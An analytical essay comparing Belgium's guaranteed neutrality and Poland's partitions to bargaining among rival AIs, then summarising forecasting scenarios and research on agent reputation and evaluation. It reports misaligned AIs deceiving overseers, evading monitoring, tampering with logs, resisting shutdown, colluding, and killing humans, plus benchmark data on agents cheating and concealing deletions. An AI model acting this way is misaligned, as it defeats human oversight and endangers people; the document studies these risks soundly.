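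The nineteen might also offer to keep every human alive and comfortable, and to give the defender a share of what they took. An AI that cared about human lives but not about human property might accept.

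## Belgium and Poland: two outcomes for a weak state among rivals

European powers have agreed both to protect a weaker neighbour and to divide one. In 1839, five rival powers promised to respect Belgium's independence, and when Germany broke that promise in 1914, Britain went to war with it. In 1772, three rivals, Russia, Prussia and Austria, agreed to take about a third of Poland, and by 1795 they had taken the rest. None of these powers could expect to defeat all the others combined, so each had to consider how the others would react to the way it treated the weak state.

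### A promise the rivals made to one another

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. Article 7 of the *Treaty of London, 1839* made it "an Independent and perpetually Neutral State" that had to stay neutral towards everyone, so no power could gain it as an ally. Britain, Austria, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed the arrangement.

This made Belgium a test of good faith among the five. A state that sees how a peer treats the weak normally has to guess whether the peer would treat an equal the same way. But under the guarantee, a power that invaded Belgium would also break its word to four equals, whether or not any of the five cared about Belgium.

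The guarantors discussed other arrangements despite their promise. In July 1870, as France and Prussia went to war, *The Times* printed a draft treaty from the 1860s under which Prussia would have helped France take Belgium. The Prussian leader, Otto von Bismarck, had leaked it to embarrass the French. Britain responded by signing a separate treaty with each side. In the treaty with France, published in The London Gazette as *Treaty between Her Majesty and the Emperor of the French*, Britain agreed to help France defend Belgium by land and sea if German armies violated its neutrality, but to take no part in the wider war. The treaty with Prussia covered a French violation in the same way. Each side therefore knew that invading Belgium would give its enemy an ally. Both stayed out, but they also shared a border and had less need of a route through Belgium than Germany would have in 1914.

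British leaders did not regard the guarantee as absolute. Prime Minister William Gladstone told Parliament in 1870 that he could not accept that a guarantee bound every party to it, whatever that party's circumstances when the time came to act. He also mentioned a common interest in preventing any power from growing without limit.

### Why Britain fought in 1914

In 1914, Germany planned to march through Belgium and defeat France before Russia could bring up its full strength. On 2 August it demanded free passage and gave the Belgians twelve hours to reply. According to the Belgian legation's message to London, recorded in Hansard (1914), Germany promised to preserve the kingdom's independence and possessions if Belgium agreed, and threatened to treat it as an enemy if it refused. Belgium refused. German troops crossed the border on 4 August, and Britain declared war that night.

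The British ambassador, Sir Edward Goschen, paid a last visit to the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg. According to Goschen's report (reproduced in Historic Dunkeld's *What is the Scrap of paper?*), the chancellor complained that Britain was going to war "just for a scrap of paper". Goschen answered that if Britain broke this promise, nobody could trust its later ones. Patton (2016) cautions that the phrase comes from Goschen's summary and may not be the chancellor's exact wording. But Bethmann-Hollweg did not deny the remark when he defended it in a wartime interview (*The Scrap of Paper, 4 August 1914*). He said he had meant that the treaty was a scrap of paper to the British, who were really fighting to keep Germany from becoming stronger, and he cited Gladstone's speech as evidence.

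Grey (1914), the foreign secretary, had given the House of Commons both kinds of reason the day before. He said Britain would "sacrifice our respect and good name and reputation before the world" if it stood aside. He also warned that if France were beaten and Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark fell under the same power, Britain would face a single dominant state across the water. Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour leader, replied that statesmen had also appealed to honour before the Crimean War and the war in South Africa.

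Grey and Goschen worried about Britain's reputation as a guarantor. The usual argument about rival AIs concerns the attacker's reputation, but a guarantor's concern for its reputation could protect humans too. An AI that had promised its peers to defend humans would look unreliable if it did nothing when humans were attacked.

Historians disagree about how much the promise mattered. Philpott (2014) regards Belgium as the moral pretext for a war that Britain could not have avoided for long. He argues that the guarantee was collective, so Britain could justifiably have ignored it if its own security had not been at stake. Isabel Hull's *A Scrap of Paper*, which Susan Pedersen reviewed in the London Review of Books, treats the invasion as a major reason Britain entered the war. Hull argues that states before 1914 took treaties more seriously than later historians have assumed.

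The Cabinet's discussions give both sides some support. Young's *Emotions and the British Government's Decision for War in 1914* notes that ministers had decided a few days earlier that honouring the guarantee was more a matter of policy than of legal obligation. On 2 August, two of them told the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, that they spoke for eight to ten colleagues who would not go to war for Belgium. There was no majority for war even if Germany attacked France, according to the Parliamentary Archives' *Cabinet Notes of David Lloyd George*. But after Germany delivered its ultimatum, most of the doubters changed their minds, and only two Cabinet ministers resigned. Lloyd George, then chancellor of the exchequer, said that the invasion of a neutral state made all the difference to him.

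The ultimatum threatened both the treaty and the coast, so its effect on the Cabinet does not show which mattered more. But the route Britain expected the Germans to take suggests that the coast did. Brock (2014) explains that British planners thought the Germans would cross only the Ardennes, in the south-east of Belgium, and that the Belgians might then merely protest. That would still have violated Belgium's neutrality, but the Cabinet agreed on 2 August only that a "substantial violation" would compel Britain to act, which left room to overlook a smaller one far from the sea. A hostile power on the coast would have been much harder to overlook because, as HistoryNet explains, Britain's control of the Channel depended on keeping that coast in friendly or neutral hands.

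Belgium's guarantors had also guaranteed Luxembourg's neutrality, in 1867. Germany occupied Luxembourg on 2 August 1914, and Britain did not go to war over it. Luxembourg has no coast, but it also hardly resisted, and British ministers had said in 1867 that the guarantee did not oblige any one power to act alone.

Britain's interest in the coast probably made it willing to consider war, while the promise helped a divided government to act together and at once. Brock also credits Asquith's handling of the crisis, and thinks that under a less sure-footed prime minister Britain would have entered the war too late and divided. Britain's decision is the only real test of the guarantee in 1914, because France and Russia were already at war with Germany, and Austria-Hungary sided with Germany and declared war on Belgium later in August.

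The promise did not deter Germany. Its foreign minister told Goschen that speed was a matter of life and death, because a slower route would give the Russians time to reach the German frontier. Brock writes that the generals had the last word and gave little weight to the political risks. A state that believes it is fighting for survival has little reason to protect its reputation for later. Germany occupied most of Belgium for four years and deported Belgian civilians for forced labour. Belgium recovered its independence in 1918.

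### How dividing Poland kept the peace

Eighteenth-century Poland was large but badly organised. Nobles elected its king, and any member of its parliament could veto a bill. *The First Partition of Poland* (Schvéd, 2021) describes a 1764 agreement in which Russia and Prussia jointly guaranteed this veto. Like the promise about Belgium, this one was explicit and made among rivals, but its purpose was to keep Poland weak.

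A few years later, Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire and wanted the Danubian principalities, in what is now Romania. Taking them would have put Russia on Austria's flank, and Austria might have fought to prevent it. Frederick II of Prussia feared being drawn into such a war. EBSCO's *Partitioning of Poland* recounts that he suggested Russia take Polish land instead, and that Austria and Prussia take shares to balance Russia's.

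Schvéd calls this method partition diplomacy. If nobody could stop a state from taking land from a weak neighbour, that neighbour's other neighbours could claim a similar amount to preserve the balance of power. Suppose three powers each have a strength of 10. If Russia alone gains 3, Austria may prefer to fight before it falls further behind. If each gains 3 from Poland, they remain equal at 13. Hanson argues that fear of one another makes the strong reluctant to rob the weak, but here the same fear gave three rivals a reason to rob Poland together.

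They signed the first partition treaty on 5 August 1772. Estimates vary, but they took roughly the following:

| Power | Land taken in 1772 | People living there |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 92,000 km² | 1.3 million |
| Austria | 83,000 km² | 2.65 million |
| Prussia | 36,000 km² | 0.58 million |

Poland lost about a third of its population and nearly a third of its land, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Partitions of Poland, 1772-1795*. Prussia took the smallest share, but that land joined two separate parts of its kingdom. Frederick's memoirs, excerpted in Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The Division of Poland, 1772, 1793, 1795*, also mention the tolls he could now collect on the Vistula, which carried Poland's trade. The three partitioning powers did not need equal areas, because each could take land that was especially useful to it.

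### Whether the partitioners lost one another's trust

Frederick II of Prussia thought that taking Polish land together would bring Prussia and Russia closer. His letters appear in German History in Documents and Images' *Correspondence Preceding the First Partition of Poland*. In February 1771, he wrote to his envoy in Russia that taking a small Polish province "could offend no one". Only the Poles would have a right to complain, and in his view they had forfeited any claim to consideration. A week later he added that the acquisition would be an opportunity to make his ties with Russia "more unbreakable than ever".

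In a letter in the same Internet Modern History Sourcebook collection, Maria Theresa of Austria called the plan "a blot on my whole reign" and said she had refused many times. But she expected no help from France or Britain, and she feared facing Russia and Prussia alone. She agreed, and Austria gained more subjects than the other two combined. An AI with some regard for humans might do the same if it thought refusing would leave it isolated and would not save them.

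Later events mostly bear Frederick out. Prussia made an alliance with Poland in 1790. The following year, the Poles adopted a constitution that would have strengthened their government. Russia and Prussia saw the reforms as a threat, sent in troops and took more land in 1793. As in the coalition model, gaining strength could make the weak party less safe. Prussia had robbed its own ally, yet Russia had been its partner in doing so. After they put down a Polish uprising, Austria joined them in dividing what remained in 1795. Poland did not regain its independence until 1918.

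The partitioners did not become reliable allies. Austria and Prussia went to war over Bavaria in 1778. But they had fought three wars over Silesia before they divided Poland, so the partition probably did not cause their distrust. France and Britain opposed the partitions but, as Schvéd notes, did nothing to stop them.

The three powers cared about appearances. According to TVP Weekly's *The First Polish Commonwealth, the artichoke of Europe*, their manifesto opened by invoking the Holy Trinity, then cited Polish anarchy and their own claims, which they called legitimate. They also made the Polish parliament ratify its country's losses. These formalities suggest that they expected some disapproval, but not enough to deter them from taking the land.

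### What separated the two cases

Strong states made promises about both Belgium and Poland, so a promise alone cannot explain the different outcomes. In Belgium's case, they promised one another to protect its independence. The 1764 agreement protected only Poland's paralysing veto, and Prussia made its 1790 promise to Poland itself, which could not enforce it. This suggests that a pact among AIs to respect humans would protect humans better than separate promises from each AI to humans.

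Belgium also had a guarantor with its own reason to act. Some French and British diplomats valued Poland too, as a weak buffer that kept its neighbours from growing. But France and Britain were far away, and Russian troops were already in Poland. Poland's neighbours had less use for a buffer once they could agree on how to divide it.

Poland was also easier to divide because it bordered all three powers. Britain did not want a piece of Belgium, and no piece could have compensated it for German bases across the Channel. Much of what humans own, such as land and energy, would be as easy to divide as Poland. The only factories able to make advanced chips might be the closest equivalent to the Belgian coast. Each AI might rather leave them to humans than let a rival control them, at least until the AIs found a way to run them jointly.

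These differences occurred together, so we can't tell from two cases which one was decisive. Luxembourg's fate suggests that a promise is weaker without a guarantor that has something to lose, but one more case is weak evidence.

Humans might also be much weaker compared with AIs than either state was compared with its neighbours. Belgium had an army and strong forts at Liège, which Germany took quickly only because it had just acquired seven very large howitzers. Its king could appeal directly to George V. British Liberals sympathised with a small, peaceful country, and Young argues that anger at Germany helped push the Cabinet towards war. AIs might not feel sympathy for humans or anger on their behalf. Poland also had an army and diplomats, and its king had once been the lover of Catherine II of Russia, but none of this saved it. Belgium is therefore a less reliable guide than Poland,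 because its rescue may have depended on advantages that humans would lack.

The people who defended Belgium's rights did not extend the same protection to everyone. Pedersen notes that legal authorities of the time disagreed about whether international law covered peoples they considered "barbarous". While Britain was fighting for Belgium in Europe, British and Belgian forces in East Africa seized so many supplies that they caused a famine.

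## A scenario in which three AIs divide the future

Belgium recovered its independence partly because a strong neighbour had its own reasons to defend it. Humans have a similar defender in AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Two AIs that care little about humans bargain with a third that values them, and the three divide the universe without a war.

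The story is a forecasting exercise, so it shows what a few people who have studied the subject find plausible and is not evidence of how AIs would behave. An earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), includes some of the same fictional companies. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it still calls predicting such events "an impossible task". The 2026 scenario's author considers its events the most likely ones, while two colleagues who helped choose them agree only that they are at least plausible. One of these colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, finds the course of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's exercises.

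Neither story is a plan. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040.

The 2026 scenario changes two main assumptions of the earlier one. The leading American company has two rivals only a month behind it, and its misaligned AI resists being shut down. The scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier.

### An alliance between two deceivers

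The misaligned AI is Agent-4, which belongs to a company named OpenBrain. Agent-4's long-term goals conflict with those of its makers, and it expects them to find out, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. China's leading AI company, DeepCent, has its own model, Deep-1, study the copy. Deep-1 is also misaligned. It gets around DeepCent's monitoring to talk to Agent-4 and agrees to work with it.

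Each AI now knows that the other deceives the humans it works for. This deceit makes the alliance possible, because neither could conspire with an AI that told its overseers everything. It doesn't make them distrust each other, as we would expect if AIs judged one another by such deceit.

In the scenario, the two AIs don't rely on each other's promises, because each would do best to cooperate while that helped and then seize power alone as soon as it could. To prevent this, they combine hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs into one organisation that runs through all of DeepCent's work. Neither can ever seize power by itself, so each continues to need the other. A common opponent also helps keep them together. In the coalition model, two parties of unequal power turn on each other once they are alone, but these two still face the United States.

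DeepCent later freezes its copies of Agent-4, but by then Agent-4 has hidden other copies around the world. Deep-1, much improved by what it learned, becomes Deep-2 and remains Agent-4's partner.

### Two AIs assess each other

After someone leaks a memo about Agent-4's behaviour, the American president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the model of a rival company called Elaris Labs, to assess each other's alignment. Elara-3 is aligned, but the government cannot be sure of it. Officials run isolated copies of both AIs and give them both systems' complete memories and output records. Over a week, the AIs decode each other's memories, set each other practical tasks and examine each other's inner workings for signs of deliberate deception.

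In the test, the AIs inspect each other, using logs that show how each has dealt with its overseers. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against humans. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, including evidence of its part in its own theft, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The government decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and has OpenBrain shut it down, while Elara-3 keeps running under strict controls.

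Agent-4 therefore does pay for deceiving humans, but humans impose the penalty. Elara-3's opinion of it matters because a government acts on that opinion.

The penalty is also incomplete. Agent-4 posts copies of itself online and tells dozens of governments that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The United States offers to share 15 per cent of its AI computing power with governments that let inspectors check their datacentres for Agent-4. More than a dozen refuse and start using Agent-4. In China, Deep-2 persuades most of the experts to doubt the test results. Agent-4's reputation suffers only among people who believe the evidence against it, and two very capable AIs are working to discredit that evidence.

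### What Elara-3 gives up to avoid a war

By late November 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have gained control of many weapons, and Agent-4 is helping terrorist groups make deadly viruses. The two AIs still put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and they expect to fall behind because the United States has far more computing power for improving Elara-3. In December, after an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris datacentre fails to start a wider war, they decide to settle. They contact Elara-3 directly and offer to leave Earth to it in return for most of the rest of the universe.

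The three agree that Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of space and Agent-4 25 per cent. Elara-3 will hold the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is stronger than any government that hosts Agent-4. Deep-2 is about to betray the Chinese government, so it gets a larger share partly because it has deceived humans.

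Elara-3 and the United States are the stronger side and would probably win a war, yet they get only a quarter. According to the AI Futures Project, Elara-3 accepts this because it wants to avoid the death and destruction of a war and would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything. The other two AIs are more willing to gamble because they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing and because the prize includes whole galaxies.

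A rough calculation separates the two reasons. Suppose the winner of a war would get everything, and the alliance would have a 10 per cent chance of winning. If the alliance cares only about its average share, it will accept any offer above 10 per cent. If Elara-3 also cared only about that, it would refuse any deal that gave it less than 90 per cent.

Now suppose that Elara-3 values space by the square root of its share, like the AI averse to large losses in the earlier example. A 90 per cent chance of everything is then worth the same to it as a certain 81 per cent, because 0.9² = 0.81. Aversion to risk therefore lowers the least it would accept by only 9 percentage points. It would settle for 25 per cent only if it counted the harm of a war as equal to 40 per cent of the value of owning everything, since

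√0.25 = 0.9 − 0.4.

On these numbers, Elara-3 gives up most of what it concedes in order to spare human lives. Both sides would prefer any share for Elara-3 between 25 and 90 per cent to a war, and it ends up with 25 per cent, the least it would accept.

Elara-3 therefore loses a large share because its rivals know it cares about humans. They learn from its attitude to humans that they can threaten it by threatening people. An AI that expected to bargain with such rivals might want them to think it cared less about humans than it did.

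Elara-3 would lose less if it could prove in advance that it would refuse anything below, say, 60 per cent, because the alliance would still prefer 40 per cent to a war it would probably lose. But the alliance could also commit to a minimum of its own, and if the two minimums added up to more than 100 per cent, the two sides would fight a war that neither wanted.

Elara-3 could also have tried to divide its opponents, though the scenario doesn't explore this. It might have offered 30 per cent of space to Agent-4 to change sides, which would have left up to 70 per cent for humans if Agent-4 and Elara-3 could then defeat Deep-2. Agent-4 would have had good reason to believe the offer because Elara-3 was honest. However, Deep-2 could have responded by raising Agent-4's share to 35 per cent and keeping 40 per cent for itself.

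An aligned AI does not always have to give up so much. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings for the 2025 story. In the more hopeful one, OpenBrain slows down, shuts Agent-4 off and builds an aligned successor, Safer-4. Safer-4 bargains with a misaligned Chinese model, DeepCent-2, and gets most of space because it and the United States are stronger. DeepCent-2 does not demand extra for sparing human lives. The alliance in the 2026 story can make that demand because it has spent weeks preparing to make a war as terrible as possible.

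### Consensus-1 and the cost of doing without trust

None of the three AIs expects the others to honour the deal once they are strong enough to break it, so they design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. This is a joint successor like the kind Ruthenis describes, except that the AIs that designed it continue to exist. Consensus-1 will run on new chips that can run nothing else. Once most of the world's AI chips are of this type, anyone who breaks the deal will have to fight Consensus-1.

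Kokotajlo and colleagues, who invented the device for the 2025 story, explain why it would not require goodwill. Suppose two sides each have 100 units of computing power, and one attacks when both have replaced 30 per cent of their chips. The attacker's 30 replaced units would be used to enforce the treaty against it, so it would have 70 units against 130. The arrangement is weaker if the sides are unequal. If a side with 200 units attacked one with 100 after both had replaced 20 per cent of their chips, it would have 160 against 140. It would remain stronger until a quarter of the chips had been replaced.

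In the 2026 scenario, making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year. Until inspectors have better methods, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. They also watch closely for hidden datacentres and laboratories. The economy falls into disarray.

The deal needs these precautions because none of the parties trust each other. AIs with long records of keeping their word might have needed fewer, so a good reputation would have been worth something, though perhaps not much, because an AI that won by a surprise attack would never need a partner again. Most of the harm from the shutdown also falls on humans, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 have no wish to spare them.

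Most governments know only about a public arms control treaty. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division of space, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 hide it from the countries that rely on them. China's leaders find out too late that Deep-2 has betrayed them, and Elara-3 later helps overthrow them. The author notes that leaders who trust Consensus-1 cannot get a credible commitment from AIs so much more intelligent than they are. Humans in this story can join a binding agreement only through an AI that is loyal to them.

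The deal holds in this scenario, but the author does not claim that this is the likely outcome. The author also found it plausible that the deal would collapse and a world war would follow, but chose this version largely because it was easier to work out. The author tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and the author is unsure whether those problems reflect something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

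### The same device when no AI speaks for humans

In the other ending of the 2025 story, OpenBrain keeps racing and leaves Agent-4 in charge of its research. Agent-4 builds a more capable successor, Agent-5, whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. In 2028 DeepCent-2 realises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans.

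Both AIs then urge their governments to build more weapons, each pointing to the danger from the other country. In 2029 they propose a peace deal in which America and China replace them both with a new AI, Consensus-1. The two AIs design it to serve only their own goals, but people believe it will want both countries to flourish. For months it treats people extremely well, and they trust it more with each week that passes without a betrayal. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons when humans get in the way of its factories.

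| | Race ending (2025) | Slowdown ending (2025) | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs that make the deal | Agent-5, DeepCent-2 | Safer-4, DeepCent-2 | Elara-3, Agent-4, Deep-2 |
| AI that values humans | None | Safer-4 | Elara-3 |
| Division of space | A compromise between the two AIs | Most to Safer-4, the rest to DeepCent-2 | 25% to Elara-3, 25% to Agent-4, 50% to Deep-2 |
| Outcome for humans | Nearly all die | They survive | They survive |

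Each story has at least two powerful AIs, and they avoid a war. Humans survive only when one of the AIs values them and the others would rather settle with it than fight it. Rivalry alone doesn't protect humans in the race ending, and once Consensus-1 has replaced both AIs, it has no peers whose opinion could restrain it.

The defender also has to be strong. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 had been 95 per cent sure of winning a war, they would have had no reason to offer Elara-3 more than 5 per cent of space. Elara-3 is strong because the president makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to Elaris Labs. He could have merged Elaris into OpenBrain instead, and humans might then have had no defender. Agent-4 and Deep-2 also care little about Earth, so they lose little by giving it to humans.

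According to the author, having more leading companies makes it more likely that at least one will succeed at alignment. If each of three AIs had the one-in-ten chance of being aligned that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine, and the chances were independent, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one was aligned. But companies that use similar methods might all fail together. Having more companies also makes it more likely that at least one AI is misaligned. Such an AI has advantages because it can break laws and cause harm without anyone's permission.

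### An AI that offers to betray its own side

The slowdown ending contains the clearest case of an AI whose treatment of humans does not damage its standing with a peer. DeepCent-2 opens its secret talks with Safer-4 by admitting that it cares nothing for China and would sell out the Chinese people for very little. It later agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow their government in return for a few per cent more of space. Safer-4 values humans, yet it makes the deal. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that there is "no question of trust between them", because both AIs know that there is none. DeepCent-2 therefore has no trust to lose, and it doesn't need any because Consensus-1 will enforce the bargain.

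Reputation therefore matters little in the stories, because in them AIs can build a reliable enforcer. Gatlen, who published a long response to the 2025 story, doubts that Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could build one. Like Assadi, Gatlen worries that the less capable party, here DeepCent-2, could not check the design for tricks. DeepCent-2 would want better terms to make up for the risk, perhaps better than Agent-5 would accept. Combining the two AIs' goals might also take too long. Gatlen guesses that there is a 90 per cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values accurately.

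Gatlen suggests that Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 might prefer a lottery to a fight. Suppose a fight would destroy both AIs half the time, while Agent-5 would win 40 per cent of the time and DeepCent-2 10 per cent. They could agree to delete one of them at random, with an 80 per cent chance that Agent-5 survived. This would double each AI's chance of ending up in control. But no third party could force the loser to accept deletion, and humans would gain nothing, since the winner would rule alone.

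If Gatlen is right, AIs would need some other reason to believe one another. DeepCent-2's opening offer might then be a serious mistake, because Safer-4 would have to consider whether an AI that betrayed its own country for a few per cent of space would be any more loyal to a foreign partner.

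## Records of AI conduct that other AIs could consult

In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 admits to Safer-4 that it would sell out the Chinese people. Most AIs would have good reason to hide this, so their peers would need another way to find out. Testing firms, developers and governments already keep records of how AI systems behave. Computer scientists have also designed systems in which AI agents would check one another's histories before working together.

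### How much an incomplete record reveals

The observer in the earlier example gives its peer even odds of being a U, which seldom betrays humans, or an S, which often does. If the observer could see everything its peer did, a betrayal would raise the probability it gives to S to 92 per cent, and good treatment would lower it to 30 per cent.

If the observer has to rely on a record that includes only three in ten betrayals, a recorded betrayal is as damaging as before, but a clean record lowers the chance of an S only to 45 per cent, because most betrayals go unrecorded. If the record also contains false accusations against one in ten AIs that betrayed nobody, an accusation raises the chance only to 67 per cent.

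| Chance that the peer is an S | Observer sees everything | Record misses 70% of betrayals | Record also contains false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| After evidence of a betrayal | 92% | 92% | 67% |
| After no such evidence | 30% | 45% | 47% |

An incomplete record therefore gives an AI little credit for treating humans well, and it does less to deter mistreatment. An AI with a 30 per cent chance of exposure will refrain from mistreating humans only if the trust it could lose is worth more than about 3.3 times what it would gain.

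### Histories that agents could check before hiring one another

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes how an AI agent could decide which other agents to trust with a task. In the framework, an agent's reputation is its public history of reliability, while trust is a private threshold that each client sets for each job. An agent with a good reputation might still fall short of the threshold for a dangerous job.

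The simplest proposed form of reputation is a ledger that nobody can alter. For each task, it would show whether the agent succeeded, what resources it used, whether it met the deadline and kept to the agreed constraints, and how good the client thought the result was. Alternatively, other agents could sign credentials to vouch for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. A third approach would score how an agent worked, including how clearly it explained its reasoning and whether it followed set safety protocols.

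Clients would use these histories to rule out unsuitable candidates and decide how closely to supervise the rest. An agent with a poor history might face a cap on the value of its transactions, while one with a good history could work almost unsupervised. An agent whose score fell suddenly would immediately lose access to data and tools. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to give agents a strong financial reason to behave reliably.

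A client may know little about what happens further down a chain of contracts. If agent A hires B, and B hires C, A normally receives B's signed summary of C's work and doesn't watch C directly. An AI could leave the mistreatment of humans to a subcontractor, and its client might never hear of it.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An agent that succeeds at 99 per cent of easy tasks and 60 per cent of hard ones would have an overall success rate of about 97 per cent if it took 95 easy tasks and 5 hard ones. A better agent that succeeds at 99 per cent of easy tasks and 80 per cent of hard ones would score only 89.5 per cent if it took 50 of each.

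It is easy for an AI system to keep its commitments to people while courts can punish it for breaking them, so it could build up a record of years of perfect conduct before it had a real opportunity to rob them.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a design for markets where agents do software work. Each entry in an agent's history would record the agent, the task, the method of checking, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. Verifiers could range from automated tools to human experts. An agent would have a separate card for each kind of work, and recent results and rigorous checks would count for more.

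In their example, a client needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, but only 10 security audits, which automated scanners checked. A newer agent has completed 30 audits with an 85 per cent success rate, all checked by experts. A system with a single overall score would probably pick the first agent. Under the proposed design, the client ignores the debugging work and prefers the second agent. The client could also make the first agent put up a larger deposit, which the agent would lose if it did badly.

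Separate cards would stop an agent from using its record on easy debugging jobs to win a difficult audit. But an agent might still fill its security card with easy audits, because the weights depend on how strong and recent the checks are, not on how hard the work was. Agents and verifiers could also collude to approve bad work. Chishti and colleagues suggest choosing verifiers at random and having others repeat the checks.

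### Whether these designs would record harm to humans

Neither design records harm to humans separately from poor work. Suppose an AI that manages property hires another AI to empty a block of flats by the end of the month. The second AI lies to the tenants about their rights, and they leave on time. The ledger would show that the AI completed the task on time and satisfied the client. Tomašev and colleagues' constraints can include ethical and legal limits, so the lie could count against the AI, but only if the contract or a safety protocol prohibited it.

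Elsewhere, Tomašev and colleagues criticise present systems in which AI assigns work to people, because those systems ignore the workers' welfare. They also worry that carrying out a human's malicious orders could unfairly damage an agent's reputation, and they want audits to put the blame on whoever gave the orders. An agent that harmed people on orders might then keep its good reputation, although they also want agents to refuse such orders where appropriate.

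The separate cards in *AgentReputation* create another obstacle. Even if an agent had a card for its treatment of humans, a client choosing a security auditor would look only at the security cards, so the agent would have only a partial reputation, in Cole and Kehoe's sense. Separate cards make sense for skills, since a good debugger may be a poor auditor. But dishonesty may carry over more readily from one kind of work to another, so it might be sensible to add an honesty card that clients would check for every job.

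### Public records of how AIs treat people

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI behaviour. It covers 17 sets of tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8, so small differences among the lowest scores mean little. The gap between those models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be chance.

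Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. That harmed people, but cheating an automatic scorer may harm nobody directly. Other tests in the tracker come closer to measuring how models treat users. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 per cent for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and 30.7 per cent for dark patterns (manipulative tactics).

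In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues more directly measure how models treat people. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and had an AI judge score them. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1 per cent. The best and worst models were 38.6 percentage points apart on avoiding harm and 15.9 apart on being helpful, so an observer could distinguish these models more easily by the harm they do than by the help they give. But the rankings changed with the choice of tests and their weighting, and the AI judge agreed with the majority of the human experts in only 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed.

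Tests are also weak evidence of character because an AI may behave better when it knows that someone is testing it. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which models recognised evaluations and adjusted their behaviour. Records of ordinary use avoid this problem but have others. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts, and an AI classifier rates 121 of them severe. Nobody has verified the incidents, and a popular model will attract more complaints than an obscure one that behaves worse.

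Developers have much better records of ordinary use. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations to measure how often Claude undermined users' judgement. A rival AI could read the published results, but it would have to trust Anthropic's account of its own product.

### Rival developers testing each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), the companies used simulated scenarios to see whether the models would help with misuse, flatter users, commit sabotage or try to preserve themselves. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed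 instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models are an early case of rivals assessing how one another's AIs behave toward people. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate that result, so it is more credible than praise from OpenAI would be. Anthropic also argued that companies should compare findings because no single team can think of every useful scenario.

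The exercise only partly resembles AIs judging one another. The companies decided what to test and what to publish, and the models had no say in whether their makers would work together afterwards. The findings on misuse also show that "treating humans well" can be ambiguous. A model that explains how to make a dangerous drug helps one person and endangers others, so another AI judging it would need to know whom it had helped and whom it had harmed.

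### Why good standing depends on humans today

AI already helps keep these records, under human supervision. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to label cheating in tests of other models. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and compared its labels with cases that people had found.

Humans also decide how much outsiders may see. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards, under rules on the scope and publication of their work. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the access looks much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to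 outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

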